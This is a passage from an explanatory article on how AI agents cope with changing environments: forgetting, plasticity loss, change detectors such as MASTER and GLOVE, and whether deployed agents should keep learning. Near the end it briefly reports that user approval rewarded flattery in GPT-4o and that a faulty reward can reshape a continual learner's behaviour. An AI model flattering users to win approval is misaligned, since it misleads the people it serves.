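The divergence may be only part of the explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on scientific questions and measured the damage to the model's circuits, the groups of components that carry out particular computations. With reinforcement learning, the model kept more of its original circuits but learned the new task more slowly, which is a problem if the site will change again in two weeks.

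Some of the forgetting attributed to SFT may also come from how researchers choose its training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that when researchers choose settings to protect old skills as well as teach new ones, SFT causes far less forgetting than earlier work suggested. Choosing settings only for performance on the new task caused severe forgetting, both with SFT and with self-distillation fine-tuning, a method meant to prevent it. Developers who test only the behaviour they are correcting are likely to choose settings this way.

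*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can itself reduce the set of problems a language model can solve. Because the model learns from its own attempts, training mostly reinforces solutions to problems it could already solve, and this interferes with its ability to solve others. A booking agent trained this way might become more reliable on simple trips but lose the ability to book unusual ones.

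Forgetting isn't always harmful. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that someone who learned tennis as a child may play badly after years without practice, and they question whether an agent has to stay good at every earlier task. The booking agent can safely forget the old checkout page unless the airline brings it back.

### When a network stops learning well

A long-trained network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained with standard deep-learning methods gradually lose plasticity as they learn one task after another. To detect this, an engineer would have to train the network on something new and compare its progress with that of a fresh network, because a test of old skills would not reveal the loss.

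Reinforcement learning is especially prone to plasticity loss because its training data keep changing. According to research reviewed in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, plasticity loss tends to occur alongside drastic changes in a model's confidence, and these changes also make clipping less effective.

There is less evidence about large language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that one earlier study found the loss in a single-layer model on an artificial language problem. Another used models with more than a billion parameters but only eight tasks, which may be too few for the loss to appear. A model that has learned eight corrections without difficulty may still fail to learn the eightieth.

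### The cost of one small change

A correction also has to update every decision that relied on the old facts. If pressing Pay now succeeds 60 percent of the time instead of 95, the payment page has a lower expected value, and so does every fare and search that leads to it. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) studies how much computation it takes to keep such values up to date.

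They proved that in the worst case, changing two transition probabilities for one action in one state can require about

$$(SAH)^{1-o(1)}$$

operations, averaged over a long series of changes. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in a task. The term $o(1)$ approaches zero as the problem grows, so the cost is almost proportional to $SAH$. With a million states, ten actions and 20 steps, $SAH$ is 200 million. A small local change can therefore cost nearly as much as solving the whole problem again.

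The proof uses the problem of deciding, given two lists of $n$ sets each, whether any set in the first list contains a set from the second. If a widely accepted conjecture called the strong exponential time hypothesis is true, no method is much faster than comparing all $n^2$ pairs. Papadimitriou and Peng encode the first list in a decision process, then change a few transitions near the end to represent each set in the second list in turn. After each round of changes, the best achievable reward is high if the current set fits inside one from the first list and low if it barely overlaps with any of them. If updating the values took far fewer than $n$ operations per round, the $n$ rounds would solve the problem faster than the conjecture allows.

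Even a rough answer is hard to maintain, because the rewards in the two cases differ by a factor of at least 25. Adding a new action is easier, because it can only raise the value of a state, so the algorithm can ignore small rises and pass on only large ones. The number of operations grows as $H^5/\varepsilon^3$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and hardly depends on the number of states. With 20 steps and a permitted error of 1 in a total reward of up to 20, the formula gives 3.2 million operations, before constants and logarithms. In this model, adding a new way to pay can take less computation than working out the effects of a change to the old one.

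These are worst-case results for methods that treat each state separately. A neural network shares parameters among states, and Papadimitriou and Peng only conjecture that a similar limit applies to it. They suggest exploring more after each change, then restarting from scratch once further exploration brings little benefit.

### Restarting on a schedule

The simplest way to adapt is to discard old data at regular intervals. Researchers judge such methods by dynamic regret, the total reward lost relative to an oracle. Suppose a learner that starts afresh loses about $\sqrt{w}$ in reward over its first $w$ tasks. If it restarts every $w$ tasks, it pays this cost $T/w$ times over $T$ tasks. Each change in the environment can also spoil the rest of a block, which costs at most $w$. With $L$ stable periods, the total is roughly

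$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{w}} + Lw.$$

For 10,000 tasks and ten stable periods, the best restart interval is about 63 tasks, which gives a total loss of about 1,900. A learner that restarted exactly when the environment changed would lose $10\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 316$. The scheduled learner does worse because it often discards data that still applies and, after a change, keeps using data that no longer does until the next restart.

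A sliding window continuously discards old data, with the same trade-off as averaging a drifting success rate. The best window length depends on $\Delta$, the total amount by which the environment changes. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) studied bandits whose reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, and proposed a window of $(dT/\Delta)^{2/3}$ tasks, where $T$ is the total number of tasks. With $d = 1$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $\Delta = 8$, the window is 116 tasks and the regret bound is about 930, ignoring constants and logarithms. If $\Delta$ is unknown, the recommended window becomes 464 tasks and the bound rises to about 4,200.

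Sliding windows are harder to use when actions affect later states. Learning algorithms often act as if the environment were the most favourable one that fits their data. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that when the data come from a changing environment, this approach can produce a model in which some states take extremely long to reach, which can hurt performance. The paper's algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, avoids this by allowing for a wider range of possible environments. It requires $\Delta$ as an input, but the BORL method in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) does not.

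### A detector that needs no advance knowledge

An engineer rarely knows how often a website will change. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) proposes a method called MASTER that doesn't need this information. It works with any learning algorithm that performs well in a nearly stable environment and produces an optimistic estimate of the best possible reward. MASTER schedules copies of the algorithm to run for different lengths of time and always follows the shortest one scheduled for that moment. Short runs can reveal large changes quickly, while longer runs can reveal smaller ones.

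MASTER restarts if either of two tests detects a change. If a copy earns much more than an earlier estimate of the best possible reward, something must have improved. If the agent earns much less than its estimates, something has probably become worse. The table compares MASTER's regret with that of the other methods, leaving out constants, logarithms and factors such as the number of states.

| Method | Problem | Must know in advance | Regret |
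|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed restarts, windows or discounting | Several kinds | $L$ | $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ at best |
| Sliding window | Linear bandits | $\Delta$ | $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| SWUCRL2-CW | Tasks without a fixed end | $\Delta$ | $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ |
| BORL | Tasks without a fixed end | Nothing | $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4} + T^{3/4}$ |
| MASTER | Bandits and tasks with a fixed end | Nothing | The smaller of $\sqrt{LT}$ and $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}$ |

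No method can achieve a lower order of regret than MASTER, even one given $L$ and $\Delta$ in advance. The sliding-window bound for linear bandits is less certain, because Wei and Luo report a technical flaw in several similar analyses. Correcting the flaw raised the bounds in those analyses to about $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$.

However, a bound that leaves out constants can be useless in practice. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, put the constants back. For the test that looks for a decline, the gap between estimated and actual average reward has to reach at least

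$$\frac{18(\log_2 T + 1)\ln(T/\delta)}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\delta$ is a permitted probability of error, less than 1. For 100,000 tasks, this is more than 11. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap can never exceed 1, so the test can't detect even a total collapse.

Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER needs at least 1.24 billion tasks for its detection to work, a figure that comes from the stricter of its two tests. By their formula, the other test could in principle act after about 80 million tasks, but an agent that makes ten bookings a day would need about 22,000 years to complete that many. MASTER's regret bound also guarantees nothing for up to $4 \times 10^{14}$ tasks, because until then it exceeds the greatest possible loss.

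They also ran simulations with five actions and 100,000 rounds, repeating each setting 4,000 times. The table compares MASTER with GLRklUCB, which combines a standard bandit algorithm with a change detector. In the "clear" setting, the average reward of some actions moved by 0.1 to 0.4 at each change. In the "subtle" setting, the worst action became slightly better than all the others.

| Changes that occurred | Detected by MASTER | Detected by GLRklUCB, clear | Detected by GLRklUCB, subtle |
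|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 69.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 136.9 | 83.8 |
| 3,163 | 0 | 98.5 | 148.4 |

GLRklUCB detected most clear changes when they were rare. When they occurred about every 32 rounds, it raised an alarm for only about 3 percent of them, and some of those alarms may have been false. A detector can therefore miss most changes when they occur too often for it to collect enough data between them.

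Gerogiannis and colleagues explain that if the environment changes by at least some fixed amount at every step, the lowest possible regret grows in proportion to $T$, so no detector can prevent this growth. With a change of 0.001 per task, $\Delta = 0.001T$ and the formula $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ gives $0.1T$, or a loss of about 0.1 per task however long the agent learns.

### Trying what the agent has stopped using

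A detector will miss a change in anything the agent no longer tries, and will be slow to detect one in anything the agent rarely tries. Suppose the agent avoids an airline because only 60 percent of its bookings succeed, and the airline then fixes its site, raising the rate to 90 percent. By the earlier delay rule, detecting the improvement takes about 41 bookings with that airline. If the agent uses it for one task in 20, the delay is more than 800 tasks.

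GLRklUCB therefore tries every action from time to time, a practice called forced exploration. *DAL* (2025) turns this into a general recipe that combines a change detector, forced exploration and any good algorithm for stationary bandits. Unlike MASTER, it checks for changes in the rewards themselves. A later paper, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), reports consistent improvements over earlier methods in nine kinds of bandit problem. These results don't cover 20-step tasks, where forced exploration is also riskier because every test of the airline could cause a failed booking for a real customer.

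Relearning also takes time. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that most research pauses the environment while the agent trains, but real environments keep changing. In the paper's example, a robot has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box. If it observes the box every second, it can predict the box's position well but has time for only one policy update between observations. If it observes the box every three seconds, it has time for three updates but predicts the position less accurately. The paper's method chooses the training time by balancing the error from too few updates against the error from poor predictions.

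### Recognising conditions that have returned

If an old version of a site returns, the agent can reuse what it learned the first time. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) keeps separate estimates for each regime, or set of conditions, it has met. It runs a CUSUM test on its prediction errors, and when the test signals a change, it checks how well each stored regime explains the recent observations. It reloads the best match if the fit is good enough and otherwise starts a new regime.

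Suppose the agent has stored two regimes, in which bookings succeed 90 and 40 percent of the time, and only three of the last ten bookings succeeded. The observed sequence of successes and failures has a probability of $0.4^3 \times 0.6^7 \approx 0.0018$ in the second regime, about 25,000 times its probability in the first. Ten bookings are therefore enough to choose between the two regimes, but far too few to learn a new policy. If a third stored regime had a success rate of 30 percent, the sequence would be only 1.2 times as probable in it as in the second, and the agent could easily load the wrong one.

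*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) applies the same idea to tasks with many steps by building a library of environment models and policies. Padakandla and colleagues' method stores separate action values for each regime and uses advance knowledge of the regimes' order. In *Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, 2022), the agent trains a separate expert policy for each environment, with safeguards to protect the live system while it explores. Hamadanian tested this on video streaming and on handling slow jobs in computer systems, and found that identifying the environment, training separate experts and using safeguards were all necessary.

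Separate policies also reduce forgetting and make failures easier to diagnose. Training the policy for one checkout page leaves the policy for the other unchanged, and an engineer can compare failures within each regime. But if the agent assigns runs to the wrong regime, it trains the wrong policy and records the wrong conditions in its log, which can mislead the engineer.

### Correcting the agent's memory

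Many agents adapt without changing their weights. They store notes and past results, retrieve the relevant ones for each task and add them to the context, the text the model reads before acting. Run and Ding write such a policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$, where $o_t$ is the current observation, $C_t$ is the context and $\theta$ represents the model's weights. Because $\theta$ stays fixed, correcting the agent's behaviour means changing $C_t$.

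Run and Ding describe non-stationarity in these agents as a problem of context validity, meaning whether a past observation still supports the same choice now. A note that the "Continue" button leads to payment may have been correct when the agent wrote it, but if the site is then redesigned, the button might cancel the booking. The agent can't detect the change from the note alone, and other notes from the same period may be consistent with it. Run and Ding therefore argue that better performance with a longer context isn't enough to show that an agent can adapt. Tests should also measure how well the agent recovers after a change and whether it rejects outdated evidence.

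*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) tests an agent's old memories. It stores each situation, the action taken and what happened next. When the agent repeats an action in a matching situation, GLOVE checks how often the new outcome occurred before. If several outcomes in a row were very rare in the past, it repeats the action to collect new evidence, then replaces the old entries with the new results.

Yin and Du tested GLOVE on the WebShop store and on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. Agents built up memories in the original environment, which the researchers then changed twice. The table gives success rates in percent over 20 rounds, with GPT-4o as the model. MemoryBank is an existing system that gradually forgets old entries.

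| Memory | WebShop, original | First change | Second change | FrozenLake, original | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Simple retrieval | 85 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple retrieval with GLOVE | 85 | 85 | 95 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| MemoryBank | 85 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 45 |
| MemoryBank with GLOVE | 100 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 65 |

Simple retrieval was very useful until the environment changed, and then the agent failed every time. Old memories can even be worse than none. In another WebShop test, where the hidden rules changed but the pages looked the same, simple retrieval scored 75 after the change, compared with 87.5 for an agent without memory and 93.8 with GLOVE. GLOVE did not improve one of the four memory systems in that test, Generative Agents, which stayed at 75.

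An agent that keeps only the latest result can go on avoiding an action after it has become safe again. In FrozenLake, the first change put a hole below one square, and the second made moving down from that square safe again. An agent that overwrote old entries with new ones learned to avoid the move after the first change. After the second, it did not try the move once in 381 actions, so it never found out that the move was safe. With Qwen3-30B, this agent succeeded in 16 of 20 rounds after the first change and none after the second. GLOVE succeeded in 16 and 15 rounds. A method that periodically erased its memory succeeded in 5 and 7, because it discarded useful entries too.

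GLOVE spent extra actions on checking, so Yin and Du also compared the methods with a total of 310 actions each. GLOVE succeeded 31 times and the best alternative 18 times. The advantage over ordinary memory also appeared in all ten repeated runs of the FrozenLake test. But after the second change, simple retrieval with GLOVE had a 75 percent success rate in every run. The repetitions therefore show that the result is reproducible, but not that it would hold for other changes.

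The main difficulty is that GLOVE needs to repeat actions. If an action always has the same result, one repetition is enough. If it has $K$ possible results, Yin and Du prove that the number of repetitions

$$\alpha \ge \frac{2\left(K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is sufficient to keep the total error in their probabilities below $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$. For a payment that either succeeds or fails, estimating the success rate to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence means $K = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The formula gives 220 repetitions. A less cautious calculation would give about half that, but a booking agent can't press Pay even 100 times as an experiment.

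In such cases, GLOVE can stop using the doubtful entry and wait until the agent meets the same situation again. This variant recovered at episodes 32 and 54 after the two changes in FrozenLake, compared with 26 and 45 when the agent could repeat actions. The delay would be longer for an agent that rarely meets the same situation twice.

### The case for learning after deployment

Behdin and colleagues go further and argue that many deployed agents should keep updating their weights. Their argument applies when an agent can't reach an optimal policy but still receives a reliable reward after deployment. They accept that a checkers program that has solved the game can stop learning. But they argue that most agents face a world too complicated to learn fully in advance, so a fixed policy gradually gets worse until someone retrains it.

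One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code as programmers type and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers update the model every 1.5 to 2 hours, using programmers' responses to its suggestions. According to Behdin and colleagues, the system made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

Together, these two changes leave the number of accepted suggestions almost the same, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. If programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and accept about 30. The benefit is that they reject 49 instead of 70. Behdin and colleagues don't compare Cursor Tab with a version trained in the same way but updated less often, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from frequent updates.

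The other main example, a system Lyft introduced in 2021, was tested more rigorously. The system matches drivers with riders and learns from the results. It increased revenue by more than $30 million a year, and drivers completed millions more rides. Lyft tested it with switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in live operation. A city might use the old policy for one hour and the new one for the next. Alternating many times exposes both policies to similar weather, traffic and demand, so the comparison remains fair while conditions change.

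A switchback experiment can still mix the effects of the two policies, because each policy starts with the drivers where the other left them. If the new policy keeps learning during the experiment, the result is an average over many versions of it. That average can justify using the learning system, but it can't show that the latest version is safe.

### The objection about testing

The main objection to an agent that updates itself is that it may behave differently an hour after passing a test. Lyft's researchers concede that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult." Developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly, record how it fails and know that the tested version is the one in use.

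Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safe either, because the world changes around it. If an agent passes a test on a website and the site is then redesigned, the result is weak evidence of how the agent will behave on the new version. They recommend continually monitoring the agent for changes in performance and breaches of safety limits, and keeping a fallback policy ready. They also suggest changing the rewards or observations during development to see how the agent adapts.

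This is a good reply to the claim that freezing an agent keeps it safe, but it doesn't answer the objection about diagnosis, because monitoring can show that the agent has got worse without showing which update was responsible. Behdin and colleagues recommend treating saved models "as evolving rather than versioned artifacts", but an engineer looking for the cause needs the old versions.

The argument also depends on trustworthy feedback. A faulty reward can change a continual learner's behaviour before anyone reviews the result, and users' approval can reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be late, rare or missing, and limit their position to cases with a reliable signal. Cursor Tab gets a response to each suggestion, but the booking agent gets one score after 20 steps and may learn only weeks later that a traveller missed a tight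 connection.

### What each choice does to diagnosis

The agent in the earlier example makes ten comparable bookings a day on a site that changes every two weeks. The table shows how many bookings an engineer would have from each version of the agent before the site changes again.

| Approach | Versions in two weeks | Bookings per version | What a decline could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 1 | 140 | Something around the model changed |
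| Weekly retraining | 2 | 70 | The surroundings changed, or the new version is worse |
| Updates every two hours | 168 | 0.8 | The surroundings changed, or any of many updates did harm |

Freezing the weights makes a decline easiest to explain, because it removes one possible cause. Prompts, memory and serving software can still change, though, and the agent keeps failing until someone intervenes. Periodic retraining corrects the behaviour at known times, so an engineer can run an exchange test with the versions from before and after. But each retraining may combine hundreds of changes to the data, and the test can't separate their effects.

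With continual learning, the agent may recover before an engineer has noticed the problem. However, the booking agent would produce less than one result per version, so individual versions couldn't be compared in live use. Cursor Tab, by contrast, handles 400 million requests a day, so a version that lasts two hours receives about 33 million, enough to detect very small differences between versions.

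A continual learner is easier to diagnose if engineers regularly save a copy of it, along with the data behind each update. They can then test the saved copies on a saved version of the site while the live agent keeps learning. If copy 80 succeeds and copy 120 fails under the same conditions, testing the copies in between can narrow the cause to a few updates. This works best if performance fell once and stayed low, and each comparison takes many runs.

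Undoing the harmful update is harder. If the engineer restores copy 80, the agent loses everything useful it learned afterwards. Removing only that update and replaying the later ones is unreliable, because the data for the later updates depended on the one removed. Memory is easier to repair because an engineer can delete one entry, leave the others in place and run the task again. This doesn't remove later entries that the agent wrote because of the bad one, but the engineer can look for them if each entry has a date and a source.
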